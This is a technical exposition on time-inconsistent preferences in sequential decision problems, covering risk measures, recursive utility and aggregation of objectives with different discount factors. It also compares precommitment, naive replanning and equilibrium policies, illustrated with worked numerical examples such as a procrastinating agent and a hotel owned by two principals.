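EVaR is never higher than CVaR and is often close to it. Backward planning cannot optimize EVaR directly, but Hau and colleagues show that the best EVaR policy is also the best entropic policy for some $\beta$. Their algorithm solves the entropic problem for a grid of typically 20 to 50 values of $\beta$ and selects the best result. The agent must then keep the $\beta$ chosen at the start, much as the CVaR agent keeps its threshold.

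They compared several methods on five small problems from earlier research, using 100,000 simulated runs of 100 steps for each. The table gives the average return in the worst tenth of runs.

| Problem | Static EVaR | Static EVaR, but $\beta$ not reduced over time | Average return | Nested CVaR | Nested entropic, $\beta = 0.5$ | CVaR with a recorded risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −4.62 | −10.00 | −4.56 | −10.00 | −10.00 | −4.83 |
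| Gambler's ruin | 7.87 | 7.41 | 5.47 | 0.00 | 7.27 | 8.27 |
| Inventory 1 | 76.6 | 73.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 55.1 |
| Inventory 2 | 195 | 194 | 193 | 135 | 153 | 82 |
| River swim | 382 | 217 | 379 | 217 | 217 | 101 |

Nested CVaR did worse than ignoring risk on every problem, even though the score is itself a CVaR. Failing to reduce $\beta$ also made results much worse on two of the five problems. The method with a recorded risk level, which follows Chow and colleagues, did best in gambler's ruin and worst in river swim. Hau and colleagues suggest that its known error may be one reason for its weaker results, and a coarse grid may be another. These problems are small enough to solve from a full table of probabilities, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods compare in deep learning.

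### Separating risk from time

Economists often apply a curved utility function to each period's consumption before adding up the results. The curve makes the agent avoid both gambles and streams that are high in one period and low in the next. A designer may want only one of these effects. A data centre's cooling agent, for instance, might need to avoid gambles but have no reason to prefer steady rewards to uneven ones.

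Recursive utility separates the two. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced it in 1978 for problems with a last step, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin extended it in 1989 to problems without one. In the form that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give, the agent first turns the uncertain future value into an equivalent certain amount, $m_t$, and then combines that amount with the present reward:

$$m_t = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\theta}\big]\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\theta}}, \qquad V_t = \Big((1-\gamma)\, r_t^{\,1-\rho} + \gamma\, m_t^{\,1-\rho}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

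Rewards must be positive. The parameter $\theta$ sets the agent's aversion to risk, and $\rho$ sets its aversion to uneven reward streams. If the future value is 1 or 4 with equal probability, $m_t$ is 2.25 when $\theta$ is 0.5 and 1.6 when $\theta$ is 2, for any $\rho$. When $\theta = \rho$, the agent ranks plans exactly as an ordinary discounted sum of curved utilities would.

Raising the value of any possible next state never lowers the current value, so the agent can plan backward and will keep to its plans. But recursive utility, like a nested risk measure, can depend on when the agent learns something. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, $\theta = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The next reward is 1, and the value after that will be 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the agent learns which value it will get only after the next reward, the value at the next step is a certain 1.28. If it learns before the next reward,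 the value at the next step is either 1 or 2.25, which is equivalent to a certain 1.38. With $\theta = \rho = 0.5$, the equivalent certain value is 1.56 in both cases.

The agent with $\theta = 2$ would therefore give up some reward to hear the result a step sooner, even if it could not use the information. Pitis's argument for a reward plus a discounted average does not apply to this agent, because it assumes that it makes no difference whether a lottery takes place before or after an action. A designer who uses recursive utility should check whether the agent can buy early information, since it may spend resources on forecasts that cannot change what it does.

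## Combining objectives that have different discount rates

An agent may have several objectives that call for different discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, mention manufacturing, where component prices and production costs fall over time at unrelated rates. The obvious way to combine such objectives is to add their discounted sums. The total is usually not dynamically consistent, even though each sum is consistent on its own.

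*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* illustrates this with a procrastinator, an agent that either plays or works each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 to an objective with $\gamma = 0.5$, and work gives 0.3 to an objective with $\gamma = 0.9$. One day's choice doesn't affect the options on later days.

| Plan | Value to the play objective | Value to the work objective | Total |
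|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so the agent plans to play today and work from tomorrow on. The next day it recalculates both values, counting delay from that day, and gets the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It does this forever and ends up with a total of 1.00, the worst of the four.

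### Why the discount factors have to match

Pitis proves that giving the two objectives different fixed weights cannot solve the problem in general. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each objective, and the combined agent, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The preferences of each objective, and of the combined agent, are dynamically consistent.
- None of these preferences depends on the date or the past.
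- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined agent.

No combined agent can meet all four conditions if the discount factors differ and more than one objective counts.

The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the first and last assumptions, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, apart from a constant that we can ignore:

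$$U = \sum_i w_i U_i$$

The other two assumptions give the combined agent a Bellman equation of the general form derived earlier, with a reward $R$ and a discount $\Gamma$. Now take an action followed by a continuation $\Pi$. Objective $i$ values this at $R_i + \gamma_i U_i(\Pi)$, so there are two ways to write the combined value:

$$\sum_i w_i \big(R_i + \gamma_i U_i(\Pi)\big) = R + \Gamma \sum_i w_i U_i(\Pi)$$

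Collecting the terms that depend on $\Pi$ gives

$$\sum_i w_i (\gamma_i - \Gamma)\, U_i(\Pi) = R - \sum_i w_i R_i$$

The right-hand side is the same for every continuation, so the left-hand side must be too. If two continuations differ only in how much play they bring, the left-hand side is the same for both only if $\Gamma$ equals the play objective's discount factor, 0.5. By the same argument, two continuations that differ only in how much work they bring require $\Gamma$ to be 0.9. The combined agent's discount factor must therefore equal that of each objective, so the objectives' discount factors cannot differ.

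Suppose one continuation will be worth 1 to the play objective and 0 to the work objective, and another will be worth 0 to play and 1 to work. With equal weights, the agent will be indifferent between them once it reaches them. One step earlier, discounting makes them worth 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent strictly prefers the second. Other weights change which continuations tie but don't remove the inconsistency.

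A designer therefore has to give something up, and the procrastinator behaves differently in each case:

| What the designer gives up | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Different discount factors | Plays every day if both objectives use 0.9, since 0.5 is more than 0.3 |
| Counting more than one objective | Works every day, if work is the one that counts |
| Dynamic consistency | Plans to work from tomorrow, but plays every day |
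| Preferences that ignore the past | Plays today, then works |

### Letting the weights change

Pitis recommends the last of these. The agent keeps one extra number for each objective, $y_i$, which starts at the objective's weight. It adds up the rewards as $\sum_i y_i r_i$, discounts the total with a single factor $\gamma$, and updates each number after every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}\, y_i$$

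After $t$ steps, $y_i$ has been multiplied by $(\gamma_i/\gamma)^t$. Discounting by $\gamma^t$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\gamma_i^t$, which is the weight that the objective gave this date at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play shrinks:

| Day | Number for play | Weighted reward for play | Weighted reward for work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
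| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.300 | Work |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.300 | Work |

The agent plays once and then works, as it planned. The choice of $\gamma$ does not affect this behavior. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the number for play would stay at 1 and the number for work would grow to 1.8 and then 3.24.

The combined reward for an action depends on when the agent takes it, which is why Pitis calls it non-Markovian. When every objective has a constant discount factor, the elapsed time is enough to calculate each objective's accumulated discount, and Feinberg and Shwartz show that adding the elapsed time to the state turns the combined problem into a standard one. If the discount factors vary with the state, the agent has to keep track of the accumulated discounts.

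*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that, with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that stops depending on the date after a certain time. The procrastinator's policy stops depending on it after the first day. But in some problems, no policy that ignores the date from the beginning, even a randomized one, comes close to the optimal value.

### Societies whose members discount differently

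Economists encountered the problem much earlier, in groups of people who have to share a plan. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a household of two people, Constantine, who has a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, who has one of 0.8. They can choose a benefit worth 10 to each of them now or 15 to each tomorrow. The sum of their discounted values is 20 for the first option and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for the second, so they take the 10. If both benefits are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

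The household becomes more patient about distant choices because Constantine's share of the total weight shrinks with delay. The household's factor for a one-day wait is 0.65 if the wait starts today, 0.685 if it starts tomorrow and 0.716 if it starts the day after, and it approaches Patience's 0.8 as the delay grows. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, find that a group that can share resources efficiently also behaves like one person whose discount rate falls with time, under a common assumption about attitudes to risk. According to *Discounting under disagreement*, such a group's discount rate eventually falls to that of its most patient member.

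Jackson and Yariv prove that if a smooth method of combining the members' utilities respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent, it must be dictatorial, meaning that it follows one member and ignores the rest. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version, shows that voting doesn't solve the problem, because non-dictatorial voting methods produce cycles, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

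This theorem sounds like the end of the matter, but it depends on what "time-consistent" means. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines stationarity with the assumption that the group ranks plans the same way at every date. Without that assumption, a group can count several members and still keep its plans. It does so exactly when member $i$'s weight on date $\tau$ is proportional to

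$$w_i\, \beta_i^{\tau}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the member's discount factor and $w_i$ the starting weight. This is Pitis's repair, found five years earlier. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5/1.3, or about 38 per cent, and Patience's is 62 per cent. Faced with 10 now or 15 tomorrow, the household then waits, as it had planned.

The agent that didn't know its chance of surviving each step shifted weight towards high discount factors by the same formula, because having survived was evidence that the chance was high. A household learns nothing about its members by waiting a day, so its shift in weights needs another justification.

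Millner and Heal's justification is a story about twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune from a cousin at 60. A consistent planner gives each an equal share and does not intervene again. A planner who weighs them equally at *every* date returns after ten years, finds that Ada has spent most of her money, and takes some of Bertha's to make their holdings equal again. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha. Under the consistent planner, Ada's smaller weight at 70 reflects the larger share of enjoyment she had in her sixties.

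Experiments don't settle which kind of planner people are. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were more impatient about immediate payments than about delayed ones, and fewer than two per cent satisfied the paper's definition of consistency. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made one-off choices between fixed streams. Nobody asked them to choose again after the group had received its first payment, so the results show that the preferences were not stationary, but not whether anyone would have abandoned a plan. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which clearly rejected a single discount factor with fixed weights but found considerable support for weights that change as in the formula above.

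### Commitments that run out

In a second example from Millner and Heal, the people change over time, unlike the twins, who are both present throughout. A country discovers oil that will last for generations, and in each generation some citizens want to spend the income quickly and others want to save it. Suppose the two groups have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 a year. Under the consistent weights, the impatient citizens alive a century later have 1.6 per cent of the weight of the patient ones, even though, unlike Ada, they did not benefit from the earlier spending. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide by its own weights, but they don't claim that it should.

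Pitis considers two compromises for agents that serve successive generations. Under an N-step commitment, the agent keeps to its plan for $N$ steps, then resets the weights and plans again. The procrastinator plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. By the preferences of day 0, the results are:

| Days between resets | Total value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 2.93 |
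| 30 | 3.19 |
| Never resets | 3.20 |

A week's commitment removes most of the loss, but the agent would still do slightly better by working every day, which yields 3.00. It needs commitment periods of at least nine days to beat that. The people present at a reset also get much more influence than those who arrive the day after.

The other compromise, historical discounting, spreads the resets out. Each number moves only part of the way towards what consistency requires and is pulled back towards its starting weight:

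$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}\, y_i + (1-\eta)\, w_i$$

The parameter $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the influence of earlier generations fades. With $\eta = 1$, every generation follows the first generation's plan, and with $\eta = 0$, each generation plans without regard to earlier ones. In the procrastination example with $\gamma = 0.9$, work always has a weight of 1, and the agent plays as long as play's weight is above 0.6.

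| $\eta$ | Play's weight on days 0, 1 and 2 | Weight in the long run | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.556, 0.309 | 0 | Plays once |
| 0.95 | 1, 0.578, 0.355 | 0.106 | Plays once |
| 0.8 | 1, 0.644, 0.486 | 0.360 | Plays twice |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.778, 0.716 | 0.692 | Plays every day |

If $\eta$ is above 0.9, the agent plays exactly once, as the first generation wanted. It may still overrule that generation on other matters. Suppose that a festival on day 20 raises the reward for play to 3. The day-0 plan gives play almost no weight by then, so that plan is to work. With $\eta = 0.95$, play's weight is still about 0.106, which makes the festival worth 0.318 against 0.3 for work, and the agent goes to the festival. Later generations have influence only to the extent that they can undo earlier plans, so a designer cannot give them full influence and also guarantee that the agent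 follows those plans.

The designer could announce the schedule of weights in advance. The agent would then be consistent, since its weights would depend only on the date, but its plan would no longer be the best by the first generation's preferences. The group's discount factor would then also affect the agent's behavior. If it were 0.5 rather than 0.9, the agent would play exactly once whenever $\eta$ is above about 0.83.

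*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites a different approach by Feng and Ke, who define unanimity to include the preferences of people in every generation. A planner with one constant discount factor can respect this weaker form of unanimity if it is more patient than everyone it serves. The extra patience makes sense because future people count in full the benefits that people today discount. Depending on the weights, such a planner would have the procrastinator either play every day or work every day.

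### One agent for several people

An AI system that acts for several people has the same problem as the household. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that maximises the sum of the discounted rewards of its principals, the people it acts for. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. Expanding the hotel costs each of them 1 million in the year they do it, and it then earns each of them 6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

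| Years of waiting before the expansion | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob would never expand, but the best plan for the two together is to wait two years and then expand. An agent that resets their weights and replans each year always chooses to wait two more years, so it never expands.

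The agent can find the best plan by comparing Bob's gain with Alice's loss for each extra year of waiting. If it waits in the first year instead of expanding, Bob gains 1.67 and Alice loses 0.67, a ratio of 2.5. Seen from the start, the same delay a year later matters a third as much to Bob and two thirds as much to Alice, so the ratio halves each year. It is 1.25 in the second year and 0.625 in the third, when the agent should stop waiting because Alice would lose more than Bob would gain.

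The method of Bahmani and colleagues works the same way in larger problems. It first finds the policy that is best for the most patient principal, using the next most patient to break ties, and so on. Then it finds a date after which no departure from this policy can improve the result, and plans backward from there. The only memory the finished policy needs is a count of the steps taken. The method is fast unless two principals are almost equally patient. In one case, with discount factors that differ by about 0.000025, the agent has to plan 120,324 steps ahead.

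Finding the best policy without a counter is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The result would also be worse. If the agent expands the hotel with a probability of one quarter each year, the total is 13.67, which is more than it can get by always or never expanding but less than the 14.11 it can get with a counter.

All these totals depend on how the designer weighs the principals. An income of 1 a year forever is worth 3 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, so adding their values gives Alice's wishes more weight. If the designer scales the values so that this income is worth the same to both, the best plan is to wait three years.

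The designer also has to decide how much weight to give someone who joins later. Suppose Carol, who is as impatient as Bob, joins another of Alice and Bob's businesses in its fifth year. By then Bob's weight is 1/16 of Alice's, because he had more say at the start. If Carol gets the same weight as Bob, she has almost no say, and unlike him she never had more say in the early years to make up for it. If she gets the same weight as Alice, the agent may drop plans for which Alice accepted losses in those years.

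## Deciding how an agent with inconsistent preferences should act

A designer may have to accept weights that change over time, for instance because the agent imitates a person's preferences. The agent then needs a rule for acting when its earlier and later preferences conflict. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which naive replanning, precommitment and an equilibrium policy lead to three different results.

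At step 1 the agent can collect a reward of 4 and stop, or collect 1 and go on. If it goes on, it can collect 3 at step 2 and stop, or collect 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent gives rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it gives rewards at steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. Writers on the subject call the agent at each step a "self", as if a different decision-maker took over each time.

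| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self | Agent that gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | Equilibrium |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 | Naive |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 | Precommitted |

The naive agent ranks the last sequence highest, so it continues. At step 2 it recalculates with the new weights, takes the 3, and ends up with the sequence that its first self ranked lowest. The precommitted agent continues and keeps to its plan. The equilibrium agent predicts that its second self would take the 3. Continuing is therefore worth only 5 to its first self, so it stops immediately for 8.

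Both selves would do better under precommitment than in the equilibrium, with the first getting 9 instead of 8 and the second getting 6 instead of 0. They miss this outcome only because the second self, once it has the choice, does better still by taking the 3. Binding the second self is worth 1 to the first self, and the first reward has a weight of 2, so the equilibrium agent would give up as much as half a unit of that reward for a reliable way to bind itself. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to keep its plan anyway.

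### Consistent planning

In 1955 Strotz described precommitment and an alternative he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually follow. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that foreseeing one's own later choices does not always change what an agent does. Suppose an agent has 100 litres of fuel for three days, each day's reward is the logarithm of the amount used, and rewards zero, one and two days away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A naive agent, which does not foresee that it will replan, uses 54.5 litres on the first day and plans to use 27.3 and then 18.2. On the second day it replans and uses 30.3, which leaves 15.2 for the third. An agent that foresees the replanning uses the same amounts each day.

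An agent that foresees this also uses 54.5 litres on the first day. Its next self will divide whatever is left in the ratio two to one, and with logarithmic rewards that ratio adds the same constant to the value of every plan. The agent knows it will use too much tomorrow, but changing how much it saves today would not change that ratio.

In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated the selves as players in a game, which is the approach most later work takes. A policy $\pi$ is an equilibrium if, at every step $t$ and after every history $h$,

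$$V_t^{\pi}(h) \ge V_t^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \text{ that differs from } \pi \text{ only at step } t$$

where $V_t$ is the value by the weights of step $t$. The condition covers histories that the policy itself never produces. In the example, it requires the second self to take the 3 even though the agent stops before step 2.

Equilibrium behaviour is not the same as maximising some other discounted sum. Suppose the tempting reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The second self now prefers to wait, so the first self goes on, and the agent gets 1, 1, 3 instead of 4, 0, 0. It switched because a sequence it gets in neither case became worse. An agent that maximised a fixed weighted sum would do this only if two of its options were tied. Lattimore and Hutter combine two such environments to prove that no single list of weights always reproduces the equilibrium.

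### Finding an equilibrium backwards

When there is a last step, the agent can start there, let each self choose its best action, and move back one step at a time. The ordinary Bellman equation is not enough for this, because the self that makes a choice and the earlier self that judges it use different weights. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, add a correction. The value of an action to the present self is its immediate reward, plus the next self's value for what follows, minus the amount by which the next self values those later rewards more highly than the present self does. For going on in the example, this gives

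$$2 + 9 - (9 - 3) = 5$$

The formula also covers objectives that change with the agent's state and objectives that depend on a nonlinear function of the average final outcome, such as a variance penalty.

Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, starts from any policy and sweeps from the last step to the first. In each state it evaluates the available actions using the updated choices for later steps, and replaces the current action only if another is strictly better. It repeats the sweep until nothing changes.

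Suppose it starts from the plan to go on and then wait. At step 2, taking the 3 is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6, so it changes that action. At step 1, going on is now worth 5 and stopping is worth 8, so it changes that action too. A second sweep changes nothing. The first self's value has fallen from 9 to 8, which could not happen in ordinary policy iteration, where no round lowers any state's value.

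Lesmana and Pun therefore needed another measure of progress. They compare two policies at the latest step where the values of the policies' choices differ. A sweep improves the value at that step and leaves everything after it unchanged, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier policy. With finitely many states and actions, it must eventually stop at an equilibrium. If each self takes its best action rather than just a better one, a single sweep is enough to reach an equilibrium. They also derive versions that learn from simulated experience, similar to Q-learning and actor-critic methods, and apply them to choosing an investment portfolio.

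### A discount factor that changes with age

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that discount exponentially at every age, but whose discount factor changes as they get older. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4, and its discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.75 after the first step.

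| When the agent evaluates | Factor | Value of 100 at step 3 | Value of 110 at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.95 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Step 1 | 0.95 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| Step 0 | 0.75 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Step 1 | 0.75 | 56.3 | 46.4 |

The agent's ranking never changes if it keeps either discount factor constant. If its factor drops from 0.95 to 0.75, it first plans to wait for the 110 and then prefers the 100. This reversal happens because the second list of weights is not a rescaling of the first, even though both discount functions are exponential.

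If the factor converges over time, there is usually a date after which every self has the same best policy. The agent can fix that policy for all later dates and work backwards from there. The exception is when the factor converges to one of the finitely many values at which two different policies tie.

Even so, Gan and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium action for the first step is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The problem is this hard even if the discount factor stays constant until a certain step and is 0 afterwards. A switch at step one billion takes only ten digits to write down, but the agent may have to work backwards through a billion steps. The difficulty disappears if the switch comes early enough. They also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self could gain more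 than a chosen small amount by deviating. This algorithm is fast if the discount factor settles quickly.

### Several equilibria with different payoffs

A tie is enough to produce two equilibria. If the tempting reward in the first example were 2, the second self would value both its options at 6. If the second self breaks the tie by waiting, the first self goes on and gets 9. If the second self takes the 2, going on is worth only 4 to the first self, so the first self stops and gets 8.

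When there is no last step, several equilibria can exist even if no actions are tied. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists if there are finitely many possible actions and observations and the value of the distant future shrinks to zero. They take an equilibrium for each version of the problem that ends at a fixed date, and show that some sequence of these policies, with later and later end dates, converges to an equilibrium of the full problem.

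In the stopping problem where an agent with a two-step moving horizon never stops, there are exactly two equilibria. The agent would stop at every odd step in one and at every even step in the other. At each step, it prefers to wait for the larger reward if it expects to stop at the next step, and it stops if it expects to wait at the next step, because it then sees no later reward within its horizon. The agent therefore stops at step 1 with a reward of 1/2 in the first equilibrium, and at step 2 with a reward of 2/3 in the second.

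Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could pick the equilibrium that yields 2/3, because it moves first. But the second self could reason the same way and pick the equilibrium in which the *third* self stops. If every self is free to choose, the agent never stops, just like the naive agent. The equilibrium must therefore be fixed in advance.

Some equilibria depend on what the agent has done before. Suppose an agent can exercise every day, which lowers its reward by 16 that day and raises it by 30 the next, and it weights rewards by 1/(1 + delay). Today's session is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so never exercising is an equilibrium. But today the agent values tomorrow's session at −8 + 10 = 2, and every later session also has a positive value. "Exercise unless I have ever missed a day" is therefore another equilibrium, because by missing today the agent would lose all the later sessions.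 This second equilibrium exists only if there is no known last day. The agent would skip a known last session whatever it had done before, so it would have no reason to exercise the day before either, and so on back to the first day.

Economic models of saving have the same difficulty. They often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies one extra discount to everything after the present and is otherwise exponential. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model with such discounting. According to *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), Harris and Laibson proved that certain saving problems have a single smooth equilibrium when discounting is close enough to exponential.

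*Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (2025) proposes choosing the equilibrium that is best for every self, and gives conditions under which an investment problem has one. The stopping problem has no such equilibrium, because the selves at odd and even steps disagree about which equilibrium is better.

### Policies that ignore the date

Engineers often want a policy that depends only on the current state, but under that restriction an inconsistent agent may have no equilibrium unless it acts partly at random. Suppose a chore gives a reward of −4 when done and 11 one step later, and the weights are again 1/(1 + delay).

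| When the agent does the chore | Value now |
|---|---|
| Now | −4 + 5.5 = 1.50 |
| Next step | −2 + 3.67 = 1.67 |
| In two steps | −1.33 + 2.75 = 1.42 |
| Never | 0 |

Always doing the chore is not an equilibrium, because the present self would rather leave it to the next one. Never doing it is not an equilibrium either, because the present self would then do it. If the agent does the chore with a probability of about 57 per cent at every step, waiting is worth exactly 1.50, the same as doing the chore now, so no self gains by deviating.

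*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that randomised equilibria exist for very general discount functions. It also gives a two-state example in which none of the four candidate deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Under exponential discounting, an agent never needs to randomise, since some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

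Their proof first adds a bonus for randomness, or entropy, with a weight $\lambda$. The best response of the present self is then to choose action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\,q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $q(a)$ is the action's value if later selves keep to the policy. This response changes smoothly as the policy changes, which lets Bayraktar and colleagues show that some policy is a best response to itself. They then let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) uses the same approach in continuous time. Small random variations in reward have a similar smoothing effect, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses them to prove that an equilibrium exists.

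Even when an equilibrium exists, an algorithm can fail to find it. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, study the obvious method of computing the best response to the current policy, adopting it for all selves at once, and repeating. They prove that it converges quickly if discounting is strong. They also describe an agent that loses 2 units of reward at every step until it leaves a state, and can leave by giving up a further 4. The agent weights a reward $k$ steps away by the average of $0.99^k$ and $0.01^k$.

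If later selves will leave promptly, the present self's penalty for staying one more step is about 3.04, below the threshold of 4, so it stays. If later selves will stay, the penalty is about 50.7, so it leaves. The algorithm switches between these two policies forever. In the only equilibrium, the agent leaves with a probability of about 49 per cent at each step, and the algorithm moves away from this equilibrium even when it starts very close to it. The algorithm does converge in the problems with a last step that *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) covers.

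Errors in a learned model add to the difficulty. *Feedback Cycles in Exploratory Equilibria* (Wu, 2026) shows that when the weight on entropy is small, a slight error in the estimated rewards can change the equilibrium greatly, since each self reacts to the errors of those after it. If these reactions reinforce one another in a loop, the effect can grow exponentially as the weight shrinks. In one model that Wu solves exactly, the weight can safely fall only in proportion to $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Halving the weight would then require squaring the number of observations, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

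### The case for each rule

No policy is better than precommitment by the preferences an agent has when it chooses. Software can also be easier to bind than a person, because a designer can train one policy on the first list of reward weights and never let the agent recalculate. One objection is that precommitment lets the agent's preferences at one moment override its preferences at all other times, even though the day it was switched on may have no special importance.

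Lesmana and Pun add that events may depart from what the agent expected, that an agent acting for a person should remain open to re-evaluation, and that the best precommitted policy is hard to compute. The point about unexpected events matters only for events missing from the agent's model, because a policy already specifies an action for every state in the model, and an equilibrium policy relies on the same model. The point about re-evaluation is stronger, since a plan that the person will overrule is of little use. The point about computation applies to objectives such as a variance penalty, but for discount weights the agent can add the date to its state and plan backwards with the first list of weights.

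An equilibrium policy is the best choice for an agent that cannot bind itself, since it never depends on a later self taking an action which that self would refuse to take. It protects the agent from ruin in the stopping problem. But it can leave every self worse off than under a plan they could all have accepted, as in the first example.

Naive replanning needs no forecast of later preferences, and it does little harm when the weights are nearly consistent. It can even do better than the equilibrium. Suppose an agent can take one reward on one of four days, the rewards are 15, 28, 48 and 90, and the weights are 1/(1 + delay). A naive agent plans to wait for the 90 on days 1 and 2, but on day 3 it takes the 48, because 90 a day later is worth only 45 to it. In the equilibrium, the agent predicts that it would take the 48 on day 3, so it would take the 28 on day 2, and it therefore takes the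 15 on day 1. By the day 1 weights, the naive agent's 48 is worth 16, which is more than the 15 it would get in the equilibrium.

| Day | Reward today | Best later reward, if the agent kept its plan | Later reward the agent will really take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 22.5 (the 90) | 14 (the 28) |
| 1 | 28 | 30 (the 90) | 24 (the 48) |
| 2 | 48 | 45 (the 90) | 45 (the 90) |

The naive agent waits for the 90 until day 2, then gives in and takes 48. The equilibrium agent foresees that it would give in on day 2, so on day 1 it would take the 28 rather than wait for the 48. It foresees that too, so it takes 15 on day 0. The naive agent does better even by the weights of day 0, because 48 on day 2 is worth 16, more than the 15. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this effect in 1999, in which an agent that expects to give in later has less reason to hold out now.

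### Money pumps

The usual argument against inconsistent preferences is that a trader can exploit them. Suppose the hyperbolic agent that prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days owns a claim to the 100. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange this claim for one to the 110, and charges a fee of 20 cents. The exchange is worth about 21 cents to the agent, so it accepts. On day 30 the trader offers to reverse the exchange for 40 dollars. The agent accepts again, because this leaves it with 60 dollars now, and it values 110 dollars tomorrow at only 55. It ends up with its original 100 dollars, less 40.20 in fees, and the trader can repeat the process next month.

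An exponential discounter would refuse at least one of the exchanges. If it prefers to wait, it would not pay to reverse the first exchange, and if it prefers the 100, it would not pay for the first exchange.

One reply is that a trader can also profit from a series of trades with different people, none of whom is irrational. If the agent's selves are as separate as those people, each self made a trade it preferred. But the naive agent loses even by the weights it holds on day 0. Its claim was worth 3.23 dollars on day 0 without trading. After both trades, it has 60 dollars on day 30, which is worth 1.94 dollars on day 0, less the 20 cents. The agent could have predicted this loss from its own discount curve, so its mistake was to forecast wrongly.

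A better reply is that the argument counts against naive replanning rather than against inconsistent preferences in general. The precommitted agent pays 20 cents, refuses the second offer and collects 110 dollars. The equilibrium agent predicts that it would make the second trade, so it refuses the first and keeps its 100 dollars.

Foresight still leaves the trader a way to profit. If the equilibrium agent already owns the claim to the 110, it knows that on day 30 it would sell the claim for 60. On day 0, that future sale reduces the claim's value from 3.44 to 1.94, so the agent would pay up to 1.50 for a contract that stops the trader from offering to buy the claim. The trader could sell the agent this contract. A consistent agent would have no reason to buy it.

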